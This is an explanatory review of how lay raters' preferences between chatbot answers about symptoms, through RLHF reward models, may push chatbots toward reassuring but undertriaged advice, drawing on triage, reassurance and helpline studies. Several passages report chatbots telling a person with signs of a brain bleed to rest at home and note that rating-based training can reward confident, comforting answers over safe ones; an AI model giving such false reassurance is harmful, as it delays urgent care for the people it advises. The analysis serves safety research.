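# Reassurance and Urgent-Care Advice in Chatbot Answers About Symptoms: What Lay Raters Prefer

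## How symptom answers are sorted by urgency and how ratings train a model

People who feel unwell often describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they speak to a doctor. The answer usually explains what might be wrong and how soon to seek care. Companies train chatbots partly on ratings from people who read two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A lay rater is one without medical training. Lay raters might favour answers that calm the person, send the person for care, or agree with the rater's own guess. Training then carries that preference into the answers other users receive.

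Suppose a woman tells a chatbot at eleven at night that a severe headache came on suddenly that evening, that her neck is stiff and that light hurts her eyes. One reply might be that this is probably a migraine, that water and a dark room should help, and that she can see how she feels in the morning. Another might be that a sudden headache with a stiff neck can mean bleeding around the brain, and that she should go to hospital tonight. A lay rater might prefer the first reply, even though the second could save her life, because the first is kinder to a frightened person and fits what most people know about headaches.

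Chatbots can give conflicting advice about nearly identical descriptions of symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 UK adults worked through written medical cases, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

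### How many people ask

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March. It found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of all adults, 27% had used it to look up symptoms or general information about conditions, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, which is the use closest to the headache case. Among those who had used AI for health, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor.

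Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a late June survey of 3,488 adults, reports similar numbers for a slightly different question. It found that 25% ever use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In a second poll, from May 2026, KFF found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

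Conversation logs don't depend on what people remember and admit, as polls do, though they have other problems. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in January 2026. An automated classifier sorted the conversations by purpose, and nearly one in five concerned someone's symptoms, test results or conditions. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, since a worried person may well phrase a question in general terms. *Health Check*, Microsoft's account of the work by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that questions about interpreting symptoms and test results made up 10.9% of the total. About a third of those concerned new or unexpected symptoms, or 3 to 4% of all the health conversations.

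Symptom questions were proportionally more common in the evening and at night, when clinics are least likely to answer the phone. One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, often a child, partner or ageing parent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not tell from the logs whether anyone went on to seek care.

The pattern extends beyond one company's users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) examines 15,555 health conversations with ChatGPT from four countries in the Global South. Roughly a third were about symptoms or about conditions and their care.

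### Four levels of urgency and two kinds of error

Triage means deciding how soon and where a person with symptoms should get care. An answer's disposition is the level of care it recommends. Researchers need a scale and a standard to judge whether a disposition is right.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) provide a convenient four-level scale of urgency in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 vignettes (short written cases). Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines and their own experience to assign each vignette a reference level of urgency, and the researchers scored the chatbot against that level. The table gives the four options as worded in the prompt, with cases from the study's supplement.

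| Level | Option in the prompt | Cases with this reference level | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Fine to monitor at home" | Sore throat with mild fever; harmless palpitations | Overtriage only |
| B | "See my doctor in the next few weeks" | A growing mole; mildly raised liver enzymes without symptoms | Either |
| C | "See a doctor within 24-48 hours" | Sudden weakness of one side of the face from Bell's palsy; new chest pain on exertion | Either |
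| D | "Go to the ER now" | Asthma attack that the inhaler does not fully relieve; diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | Undertriage only |

Undertriage is recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and overtriage is recommending more. If the woman with the headache has a reference level of D, the advice to wait until morning is undertriage by three levels. If her message had described a mild sore throat instead, the advice to go to hospital tonight would be overtriage by three levels. A disposition can therefore be judged an error only in relation to a particular case. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of error. Undertriage can delay life-saving treatment, while overtriage mostly uses up appointments and hospital time.

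A chatbot can't rate the most urgent cases too high or the least urgent too low. Tests that use mostly emergencies will therefore find mostly undertriage, while tests that use colds and sore throats will find mostly overtriage. An overall error rate is of little use unless readers also know the mix of cases tested.

A reference level is also a judgement made from the information in the case, before the outcome is known. Doctors who send a patient with a suspected brain bleed to hospital have acted correctly even if the scan turns out to be clear. Doctors do not always settle on a single level, and in half of the 60 vignettes Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Swelling in one calf after a long flight, for instance, could warrant seeing a doctor within two days or going to the emergency department at once, because it may be a blood clot. Two raters who differ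 by one level over such a case may both be reasonable.

Other researchers divided the scale differently. Bean and colleagues used five levels matched to British services, with separate levels for going to an emergency department and calling an ambulance. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a set of test cases for chatbots that advise patients, has four labels, one of them for asking for more information before recommending anything. Error rates from the three studies are therefore not directly comparable.

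The extra label is useful because chatbots seldom give a single, clear disposition. Hua and colleagues typed a complaint of dizziness into ChatGPT-5.5, with no other details, and asked what to do. The answer began with self-care advice to sit down, sip water and avoid driving. It then gave a long list of signs that should prompt an emergency call, followed by some common harmless causes and a few questions. The list of signs is safety-netting, which is advice about the changes that should make a person seek care at once. The whole answer covers nearly every level of the scale, so one lay rater could find it reassuring and another alarming, depending on where each stopped reading.

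Researchers have dealt with such answers in two ways. Ramaswamy and colleagues required the chatbot to pick one letter, which gives tidy data but, as they acknowledge, loses the hedged advice that an ordinary conversation might produce. Hua and colleagues let the chatbots write freely and had another model, GPT-5.5, code the action each answer recommended. Two people then checked 120 of the codes. One agreed with the model on 95% of the four-way labels and the other on 85%. On the simpler question of whether an answer called for urgent care, they agreed with it on 99% and 95%. So readers can tell fairly reliably whether an answer sends someone for urgent care. They are less reliable at telling advice to watch a symptom at home from advice to book an appointment, so experiments that depend on that distinction deserve more caution.

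### From a rater's choice to a trained chatbot

The standard method for training a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already answer users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model until the second model gives its answers high scores.

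Training starts with preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual record as a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. If a lay rater prefers the calm reply in the headache example, the record holds the woman's message, the calm reply marked as chosen and the hospital reply marked as rejected. Some datasets add scores or written criticism. The plain record has no diagnosis and no reference level. It also omits the rater's reason, so a choice made for the warm wording looks the same as one made for the advice to wait.

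Developers fit a reward model to many such records. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward, which is higher for answers that raters would probably choose. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Then the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

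P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Each answer's reward determines its strength, and its chance of being preferred is its strength divided by the sum of the two answers' strengths. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Lambert notes that only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change these chances. A high reward therefore means that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, but it cannot show that the answer is safe.

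To fit the model, developers adjust it so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair they compute a penalty,

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

and they change the model's internal weights to bring the average penalty down. If the chosen answer already leads by two points, the penalty is small, about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the penalty is about 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly strong.

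Suppose 100 lay raters compare the two headache replies and 70 choose the calm one. For this pair alone, the average penalty is lowest when the formula gives the calm reply a 70% chance of winning, which happens when it scores about 0.85 points higher than the other reply. That gap depends only on how the raters split, so it would be the same whether the woman had a migraine or a haemorrhage. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so what it learns from headaches may also affect how it scores answers about chest pain or a child's fever.

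In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, typically with an algorithm called PPO or a variant such as GRPO. They include the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want, and maximising it too aggressively can produce high scores but worse answers. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the raters' preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

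Lambert describes training on ratings (RLHF) as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Symptom advice fits poorly into that last kind, because a message about a headache has no reference answer to check against unless a clinician writes one.

### What the rater never finds out

In an ordinary comparison, the rater reads two texts and picks one without learning what happened to the patient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against treating preference data as ground truth, because people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure. It adds that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Chatbot users can also be swayed by confidence. When asked to justify a choice, one participant in the study by Bean and colleagues said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

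*RLHS* (2025) proposes a method called hindsight simulation to address this gap. The paper states that, to its authors' knowledge, existing schemes for training chatbots that give advice use people's immediate satisfaction and ignore whether the decision later served them well. This could reward a chatbot for making people expect a good result instead of helping them get one. Under hindsight simulation, evaluators see a simulated outcome before they give their rating. In the headache example, a rater would learn that the woman who stayed in her dark room had a bleed before judging the calm reply.

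Without it, raters must judge each reply by whether it sounds confident, whether it fits what they already believe about headaches, and how they would feel reading it alone late at night.

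## What reassurance is and why patients ask for it

The word "reassurance" can mean a kind tone, an explanation that lowers worry, or a judgment that nothing urgent is needed. Everyday speech and much clinical writing don't distinguish between these meanings. Akyirem, Salifu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 nursing papers in *An integrative review of the use of the concept of reassurance* and describe the term as poorly defined, even though nurses' notes often contain the phrase "patient was reassured". The term may refer to what the nurse does or to how the patient responds.

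A rater may prefer the calm reply given to the woman with the sudden headache because of its gentle wording, its mention of migraine, or its assurance that she can stay in bed. The gentle wording does her no harm, but the other two may keep her from reaching hospital in time.

### Tone and verdict

A reply can be warm or cool, and it can keep her at home or send her to hospital. All four combinations are easy to write:

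| | Stay at home tonight | Go to hospital tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "That sounds miserable, and it makes sense that you're worried. This is probably a migraine. Try a dark room and some water, and see how you feel in the morning." | "I'm sorry, that sounds frightening. A sudden headache with a stiff neck can mean bleeding around the brain, and a hospital can check for that tonight. Is there someone who can take you?" |
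| Cool | "Probable migraine. Drink fluids, avoid light, reassess in the morning." | "Possible brain bleed. Go to the emergency department now." |

If the reference level is D, both replies in the left-hand column are undertriage, even though the first is kind. Preference data don't record why a rater chose a reply, so an experimenter who wants to know what raters think of urgency has to compare replies from the same row, which share a tone.

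Telling someone that a symptom can wait is true reassurance if it can, as with a mild sore throat, and false reassurance if it cannot, whatever the tone. If a headache needs urgent care, a curt reply that it is probably a migraine is false reassurance just as much as a sympathetic one.

A patient may be ill even when a careful doctor sees no reason to worry. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, a study of general practitioners' gut feelings, reports follow-up results for 1,385 patients. Two months after the consultation, 64 of them (4.6%) had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. Among patients who had given their doctor no sense of alarm, the share was about 2.5% at two months and 5.5% at six months. These figures are not rates of false reassurance, because a disease diagnosed later may not have required hospital care on the day of the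 consultation.

### The parts of a reassuring consultation

Researchers on back pain have analysed reassurance most closely. *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance* (Holt and Pincus, 2016) defines it as any behaviour by a physician that could reduce a concerned patient's worry. The idea comes from Linton and colleagues, who added that reassurance succeeds if the patient's behaviour, understanding or thoughts change. Under both definitions, a doctor can reassure a patient whose worry is justified, for example by soothing a woman with a brain haemorrhage and sending her home.

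Pincus and colleagues proposed a model in 2013 that divides the consultation into four components, drawing on a review of primary care visits in which the outlook was uncertain and patients had to manage much of their own care. Belton, Birkinshaw and Pincus (2022), in *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions*, describe them:

- Data gathering means asking open questions and letting the patient tell the whole story.
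- Relationship building means showing empathy and earning trust.
- Generic reassurance is a general statement that all will be well, such as "trust me, you will be fine".
- Cognitive reassurance is explanation: what may be going on, how it is likely to develop and what the patient can do.

Later work added validation, which means making clear to patients that the clinician believes them and that their distress is normal.

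Relationship building and validation correspond roughly to the kind tone, cognitive reassurance to the explanation, and generic reassurance to a verdict given without reasons. The warm hospital reply in the table has plenty of cognitive reassurance, since it identifies the danger and includes instructions for what to do about it, but it contains no promise that the woman will be fine. None of the four replies includes data gathering, which would require the chatbot to ask her something first. A rater who sees one finished answer may not give the chatbot credit for asking.

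The evidence on generic reassurance is mixed. Belton and colleagues argue that it lowers anxiety at once but gives patients nothing to use when the pain returns, and that it is associated with worse outcomes, especially in people who are already distressed. But *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, which followed patients for three months after they saw a GP, links it to feeling better able to cope after the visit and to slightly less pain at three months, though not to less disability. Doctors may simply have been more cheerful with patients who were going to recover anyway, but the researchers thought this explanation was limited. Their clearest finding was that patients who noticed more reassuring behaviour of any kind were more satisfied. This finding is the most relevant to ratings, which are much closer to satisfaction than to pain three months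 later.

### What worried patients and what calmed them

For *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious*, Giroldi, Veldhuijzen and colleagues (2014) filmed the morning clinics of 12 Dutch GPs. Patients scored their worry from 0 to 10 before and after the visit, and the GPs scored how important it had been to reassure each one. From 68 patients who agreed to take part, the researchers chose 21, giving priority first to visits in which the GP had been trying to reassure and then to patients who had arrived worried. These patients' complaints included chest pain, headache, a breast lump and a sore throat. An interviewer watched the film with each patient at home, usually the same day, and either could stop it at a moment that had raised or lowered the patient's worry.

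Patients feared that they had a serious disease, that the problem would further damage their body, that the treatment would harm them, or that their health would spoil the life they had planned. Most feared a serious disease, often cancer or a heart condition. Sometimes the symptom alone caused the fear, but often it had another source, such as a relative's illness, a friend's story or something in the media. One patient with chest pain was thinking of family members who had died of heart disease.

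Patients did not always show these fears. One rated their worry 0 out of 10 before the visit, then told the interviewer that their mother had died of kidney disease and that they feared it was hereditary. Several were afraid of side effects from medication, but none had told the doctor. A chatbot that receives only a typed message about a symptom has even less information than a doctor for detecting such fears.

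Giroldi and colleagues grouped the thoughts that calmed patients into five kinds. Two were about the doctor. Patients trusted the doctor's expertise, and they felt they had a good relationship. Three were about the illness, which patients thought wasn't serious, was harmless or easy to treat, or would go away. Trust in the doctor seemed to calm patients mainly by making the thoughts about the illness believable. One patient who had known the doctor for years said, "I trust him, he has never been wrong".

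Patients also wanted to know the doctor's reasons. Many felt better once the doctor had explained why the findings ruled out the disease they feared, and some needed a harmless explanation for their symptoms, such as a tense muscle causing chest pain. After a clear explanation, several saw no need for further tests, but a few wanted an X-ray or a specialist whatever the doctor said. One of them preferred X-rays to blood tests because patients could see and understand an X-ray.

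One patient with chest pain took comfort from the doctor's questions about sweating and nausea, because the answer to both was no. This kind of reassurance is valuable because, unlike a soothing tone, it depends on the facts. Asking about a stiff neck would calm a person with a harmless headache, but the woman with the headache would answer yes and have a reason to go to hospital. A chatbot can ask such questions, but it cannot examine a chest or draw on ten years of acquaintance, which were a large part of what the Dutch patients described.

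Giroldi, Veldhuijzen and colleagues (2014), in *'No need to worry'*, asked doctors about reassurance too. They re-analysed interviews with 15 GPs and interviewed 12 more, again using films of the doctors' own consultations. The GPs first tried to make patients feel safe, because they thought a frightened person would not take in an explanation. Then they argued against the feared disease, often by describing its warning signs and pointing out that the patient had none of them. They offered a harmless cause only after that. They said that simply telling patients there was nothing to worry about did not work.

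The doctors disagreed about whether to tell patients when they were unsure. Some did so openly because they thought honesty earned trust, while others hid their doubt from anxious patients. One GP had seen a man with headaches whose mother had had a brain tumour. She put the chance of migraine at 90% or more, but thought a doctor should act as if it were 100% with such a patient. This has some merit when the doctor knows the patient and will see him again, but it would be a bad habit for a chatbot to learn. If a chatbot treated a 90% chance of migraine as certain for a thousand people with similar headaches, it would be wrong in about a hundred cases. Many of those people might have nothing dangerous, but the chatbot would have no later appointment at which to notice the ones who did.

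Neither study tested whether any of this works. The GP did not suspect a serious disease in any of the patients' visits, so the interviews describe how doctors deliver good news that they believe, not what would calm a patient whom the doctor was about to send to hospital.

### Why a normal result may not settle the worry

Doctors often order tests to reassure patients. If a verdict were enough to calm people, a normal test result should do so better than anything a doctor could say. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) combined 14 randomised trials with 3,828 patients whose symptoms were unlikely to mean anything serious. Each trial compared patients who had a test early on with patients who had usual care or treatment without it. Eight trials concerned indigestion, mostly with endoscopy as the test, three concerned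 X-rays for back pain, and one each concerned headache, chest pain and palpitations.

Three trials measured whether patients still worried that they were seriously ill. After more than three months, the odds of such worry were 13% lower in the tested group (odds ratio 0.87), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.39, so the true effect could be a substantial fall or a substantial rise. Two other trials found no benefit for general anxiety. The trials give no sign of a lasting benefit for worry, but they are too few and too small to exclude one. In the headache trial, a brain scan eased illness worries more in very anxious patients than in calmer ones. The estimate for the symptoms themselves is more precise, with an odds ratio of 0.99 across ten trials and an interval from 0.85 to 1.15. Tests may have slightly reduced later visits to the doctor.

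Rolfe and Burton suggest that the relief is real but brief. They think a normal result mostly brings quick emotional relief, rather than a slower change in what a patient believes about the symptom. Observational studies they cite found that worries returned within hours of a normal result, whereas the trials measured worry weeks or months later. People still value the relief. In one of the back pain trials, patients were willing to pay for the reassurance of a normal X-ray, although having the X-ray had made no detectable difference to their concern.

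A rater scores a chatbot's reply within minutes of reading it, when any relief is strongest. If relief after a calm answer fades as it does after a normal scan, the rating will reflect comfort that may be gone by the next morning. This is an inference, because the trials tested scans and endoscopies, not advice.

Explanations might make relief last longer. Rolfe and Burton mention three trials in which a brief intervention, such as an information sheet, left patients more reassured by normal results. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes work on back pain by Traeger and colleagues, who found that structured teaching by trained practitioners reassured patients better than usual care. But in *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, a pilot trial at a chest pain clinic, patients who had already received a pamphlet gained no significant reassurance when a nurse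 went over the same information with them.

### Good news and better ratings

None of the studies described so far compares good news with bad. The best experiment that does comes from a cancer centre in Houston. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed 100 outpatients with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each. In both, an actor playing a doctor talked to an actress playing a patient who had had several rounds of chemotherapy and was too weak for more. In one video the doctor said explicitly that there were no further treatments. In the other he added vague remarks about possible future treatments, including that she might have more if she grew stronger.

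The researchers tried to keep everything else equal. Both scripts contained five empathic statements. Two actors of similar age and looks each recorded both messages with the same posture and delivery. Three of the researchers checked the films with the sound off and then listened to the audio alone. They also randomised which message and which actor each patient saw first.

Patients scored each doctor's compassion from 0 to 50, with lower scores meaning more compassion. After the first video alone, the median score was 19 for the more optimistic doctor and 26 for the less optimistic one. Over both videos, the medians were 15 and 23. At the end, 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one and 21 had no preference. Good news also affected judgements that have little to do with kindness. Sixty-three patients rated the more optimistic doctor trustworthy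 and 73 rated that doctor capable, compared with 39 and 50 for the less optimistic doctor.

Of the 79 patients with a preference, 57 (72%) preferred the optimistic message. If these choices were used as preference data, a reward model fitted to that one pair with the Bradley–Terry formula would score the optimistic message about 0.95 points above the franker one, even though the doctors were equally empathic and the hopeful remarks were vague.

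Patients also gave better (lower) scores to the doctor whose video they saw second, with a median of 14 compared with 23 for the first. This gap was about as large as the one between the messages. Randomising the order removed this bias from the main comparison, and studies that collect ratings of two chatbot replies should randomise their order too.

Tanco and colleagues changed the content and kept the manner the same. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents* (Forth, Hammerle and colleagues, 2024) did nearly the reverse, keeping the odds the same and changing how the doctor presented them. In the study, 220 parents of children born very early watched two videos about a baby with a severe brain bleed. In both, the baby had a 50% chance of survival and, if it survived, a 50% chance of impairment. One doctor spoke of the chance of surviving unimpaired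 and the other of the risk of death and disability. Of the parents, 89% preferred the optimistic version. On a compassion scale from 5 to 50, parents gave the optimistic doctor 34 and the other 15. The doctor's body language matched the message in each video, so part of this gap must be due to manner.

After the first video, the parents who had heard the optimistic wording were more likely to recall the survival figure correctly. Anxiety rose by about the same amount whichever version came first. People can evidently prefer the hopeful version of a message without being calmed by it or misunderstanding it. A chatbot that tells the woman to go to hospital can therefore also emphasize what the doctors there can do for her.

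*Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) found that high ratings of doctors' communication were associated with false beliefs about a cure. The study surveyed 1,193 US patients who had opted for chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread. Chemotherapy can lengthen these patients' lives and ease their symptoms, but it does not cure them. When interviewers asked how likely it was to cure them, 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81% of the colorectal cancer patients gave some answer other than "not at all likely". The researchers counted "don't know" as an inaccurate answer, but their findings on communication hardly changed when they did not.

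The same patients rated their doctors' communication, and the better the rating, the commoner the mistake:

| Communication score | Lung cancer patients with an inaccurate belief | Colorectal cancer patients with an inaccurate belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0–79 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjustment for other factors, patients who gave their doctors a perfect score had 1.9 times the odds of an inaccurate belief compared with those who gave a score below 80. The score was based on how often doctors listened carefully, explained things understandably, gave as much information as the patient wanted, encouraged questions and showed courtesy. None of the questions was about whether the doctor had been hopeful. Patients who had missed the most important fact about their treatment were, if anything, more inclined to say that their doctors explained things well.

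Weeks and colleagues did not record what the doctors had said. Hopeful doctors may have received higher ratings and left patients with false beliefs, as the researchers think, or hopeful patients may have rated generously and also been hard to correct. We cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right. The case for the first rests largely on Tanco and colleagues, who randomly assigned the messages their patients saw.

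### From cancer clinics to symptom questions

Like chatbot raters, the Houston patients were judging advice to somebody else, and the researchers had told them that the videos did not reflect their own illness. Their situation was otherwise considerably different. They had advanced cancer and had heard bad news many times, and they were watching a doctor's face, while a rater reads text. Tanco and colleagues warn that people at an earlier stage of illness, or with a doctor they had long trusted, might respond differently.

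Bad news also means something different in the two settings, which seems to me the weakest point in any argument from the cancer studies. The less optimistic doctor in Houston had nothing more to offer. A chatbot that sends someone to an emergency department raises a frightening possibility and offers help in the same sentence, and the person may hear either. The more optimistic doctor held out the possibility of more treatment, so in that respect the advice to go to the hospital resembles the optimistic message, and "wait until morning" resembles the less optimistic one. The cancer trials therefore support the claim that people rate hopeful speakers more highly, but they don't show which of two replies about a headache a lay rater would find hopeful.

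In *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion*, 1,025 emergency department patients reported which of 27 behaviours their doctor had shown. Careful listening had the strongest link with how compassionate they found the doctor. The patients were not comparing more and less urgent advice, so the study cannot settle whether patients prefer less urgent advice, but tone and attention may account for much of the apparent preference for reassurance.

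Akyirem and colleagues summarise a small Swedish study in which 11 people described telephoning a nurse about a minor illness, the closest setting to a chatbot in this literature. They felt reassured when the nurse was calm, asked the right questions and did not treat the complaint as trivial. They also wanted a clear explanation of how much risk they faced and clear advice on what to do next.

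## Why people may prefer to be told to seek care

Many people with a worrying symptom would rather have it checked than hear that it can wait. Lay raters who feel this way may prefer the reply that sends the woman with the headache to hospital. But some of the evidence for this preference is about what people do after getting advice, and a person can act against advice without thinking badly of it.

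### Wanting a test when cancer is unlikely

*Preferences for cancer investigation* (Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues, 2014) surveyed patients aged 40 and over in the waiting rooms of 26 general practices in England. Each patient read up to three vignettes on a tablet, one each for bowel, lung and pancreatic cancer. Each vignette described symptoms, the chance that they meant cancer (1%, 2%, 5% or 10%), the test, the likely treatment and the outlook. Patients then said whether they would have the test if offered it. In the lung cancer vignettes, the 1% case was a cough on most days, while in the 10% case the person had also coughed up blood a few times and lost half a stone.

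Of the 3,469 participants, 88% chose the test in their first vignette. Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016), in *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, give the shares at each level of risk:

| Stated risk of cancer | All cancers, first vignette only | Bowel (colonoscopy) | Lung (chest X-ray) | Pancreas (ultrasound, then CT scan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
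| 1% | 87% | 81% | 92% | 90% |
| 2% | 88% | 85% | 93% | 91% |
| 5% | 88% | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 89% | 89% | 92% | 91% |

The level of cancer risk clearly affected people's choices only for colonoscopy, the most invasive test, but four in five still accepted it at a 1% risk. Participants read in the pancreatic cancer vignettes that early detection does not necessarily improve survival, yet about nine in ten still wanted the scan. Doctors in the UK were much less ready to test. According to Medical Xpress' *NHS cancer risk threshold 'too high' for patients, research indicates* (2014), guidelines at the time meant in practice that patients needed a risk of about 5% before doctors would investigate most cancers.

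Participants wanted tests mainly for peace of mind and early detection. A rater who wants peace of mind could prefer either headache reply, because the calm one gives immediate relief and the other could lead to a scan that might rule out a bleed.

The survey made it easy to say yes, because the vignettes themselves raised the possibility of cancer and the first question mentioned no price. Risk mattered somewhat more when Hollinghurst and colleagues asked those who had said yes how much they would pay. The average was £312 at a 1% risk and £377 at a 10% risk. About a fifth would pay nothing, half of them because they did not believe they should have to pay for health care.

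In *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice*, Venning, Pearce and colleagues (2024) asked 3,013 Australians aged 40 and over to choose 12 times between two tests and no test. Choosing no test meant going back to the GP in two to four weeks if the symptoms persisted. The options varied in the type of test, the wait, the journey, the price and how well the patient knew the GP. The symptoms carried a cancer risk of roughly 1% to 3%, but the researchers did not give participants these figures.

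Waiting time and price influenced the choices most, and people were more inclined to go without a test when the risk was about 1%. The researchers used a model of the same kind as the Bradley–Terry formula, so its coefficients can be turned into probabilities. For a person with occasional indigestion choosing between one test and none, the model gives a free test with results within two weeks about a 98% chance of being chosen, with its other features set at their average. If the test costs 150 Australian dollars and takes more than eight weeks, the chance falls to about 5%. These are model estimates, and participants had three options rather than two, but the estimates suggest that the enthusiasm in the English survey depended heavily on the test being easy to get.

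A rater doesn't have to pay for the test, wait for it or travel to it. A rater comparing chatbot replies about another person's symptoms is therefore closer to the English patients than to the Australians, and may approve of advice that they would not follow themselves. *Factors affecting patient decisions to undergo testing for cancer symptoms*, an earlier Australian interview study, found that people had reservations about watchful waiting and that few worried about the risks of tests. Demand for investigation therefore predicts a higher rating for an answer that sends someone to a doctor. But the evidence concerns tests arranged through a GP, so it is a better guide to how people would rate advice to book an appointment than to how they would rate advice to go to an emergency department tonight.

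### What callers do after the advice

England's NHS 111 helpline does by telephone much of what people now ask of chatbots. A call handler, usually without clinical training, works out how urgent the problem is and recommends a level of care. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber to records of hospital visits in the next 48 hours. About three quarters of callers were told to look after themselves or seek primary care, such as a GP or pharmacist. Of these, 10.5% went to an emergency department anyway.

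The share was higher, at 18.2%, among callers with a self-care disposition, and half of those who went had arrived within about an hour of the call. But this group includes people who hung up before they heard a recommendation, so some of them were not ignoring advice.

Disregarding advice to go to hospital was more common. Two other studies found the same imbalance. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) covered NHS 111 in London, and *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* (Tran, Gibson and colleagues, 2017) covered an Australian helpline staffed by nurses.

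| Study | Went to an emergency department after less urgent advice | Did not go after advice to go |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 10.5% | 31% |
| Nakubulwa and colleagues | 5% after self-care advice, 7% after advice to seek primary care | 58% |
| Tran and colleagues | 7% (including direct hospital admissions) | 31% |

The London figure of 58% should be read with some caution, partly because Nakubulwa and colleagues counted only the first service that a caller contacted next. A person who rang an out-of-hours GP before going to hospital therefore counts as not having gone. About 34% of those sent to an emergency department had no further recorded contact with any service. Two thirds of the records did not include the advice given. Lewis and colleagues counted only major emergency departments, so some callers who seem to have stayed at home may have gone to a smaller unit.

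The first column holds the smaller numbers, but it probably would even if callers had no preference either way, because going to hospital takes a journey and several hours, while staying at home takes no effort. The imbalance is therefore weak evidence against the idea that people generally want more urgent care than they are offered. Access matters too, and in the Australian study the odds of following advice to go to an emergency department were about a third lower for people in rural and remote areas than for people in major cities.

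Many of the callers who went to hospital without being told to were also quite ill. In Yorkshire, hospitals admitted 37% of them, compared with 16% of those who went because a call handler had told them to make their own way there. The second figure would be higher if it included the sickest callers, for whom handlers sent ambulances. Even so, 37% is far too high for a group who were merely anxious. Some may have got worse after the call, and a GP may have sent others to hospital. The records don't show which cases these were and which the call handler had undertriaged, so the 10.5% is a poor measure of how much the public wants urgent care.

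Tran and colleagues also had data on what callers had intended to do before they rang. Callers who had meant to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance had 2.6 times the odds of going compared with those who had planned to look after themselves, both when the nurse told them to go and when the nurse recommended something less urgent. Nurses did not always ask about intentions at the start of the call, so the advice may have influenced some of the answers, but many people seem to have partly followed the plan they already had.

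Helpline records predict differences in what callers do, but they don't measure how callers rated the advice. A man who stays at home after a call handler sends him to hospital may think the advice was right but have nobody to look after his children. Similarly, a woman who goes to hospital against advice may still have found the call handler kind and sensible. If the records are relevant to ratings at all, they suggest that raters may judge an answer partly by whether it agrees with what they would have done.

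### Warnings and the look of competence

The hospital reply in the headache example mentions bleeding around the brain, which the calm reply leaves out. That alone may make the hospital reply's author seem to know more. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015), US adults read pairs of short product descriptions, supposedly by two different people, and chose which author seemed more competent. Apart from one sentence, the two descriptions gave nearly the same information. In a pair about a guided trek in the Amazon, one author mentioned leeches that can cause serious burns, and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers.

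For the trek, 73% chose the author who mentioned the leeches and 22% chose the other. The split was 69% to 26% for a computer program that might damage the hard disk, and 56% to 41% for a wildebeest stew that might turn bitter. Boyer and Parren tested these shares against a chance rate of one in three, because participants could also answer "don't know". Hardly anyone did, so one in two is a fairer chance rate, and the stew result is weak against it.

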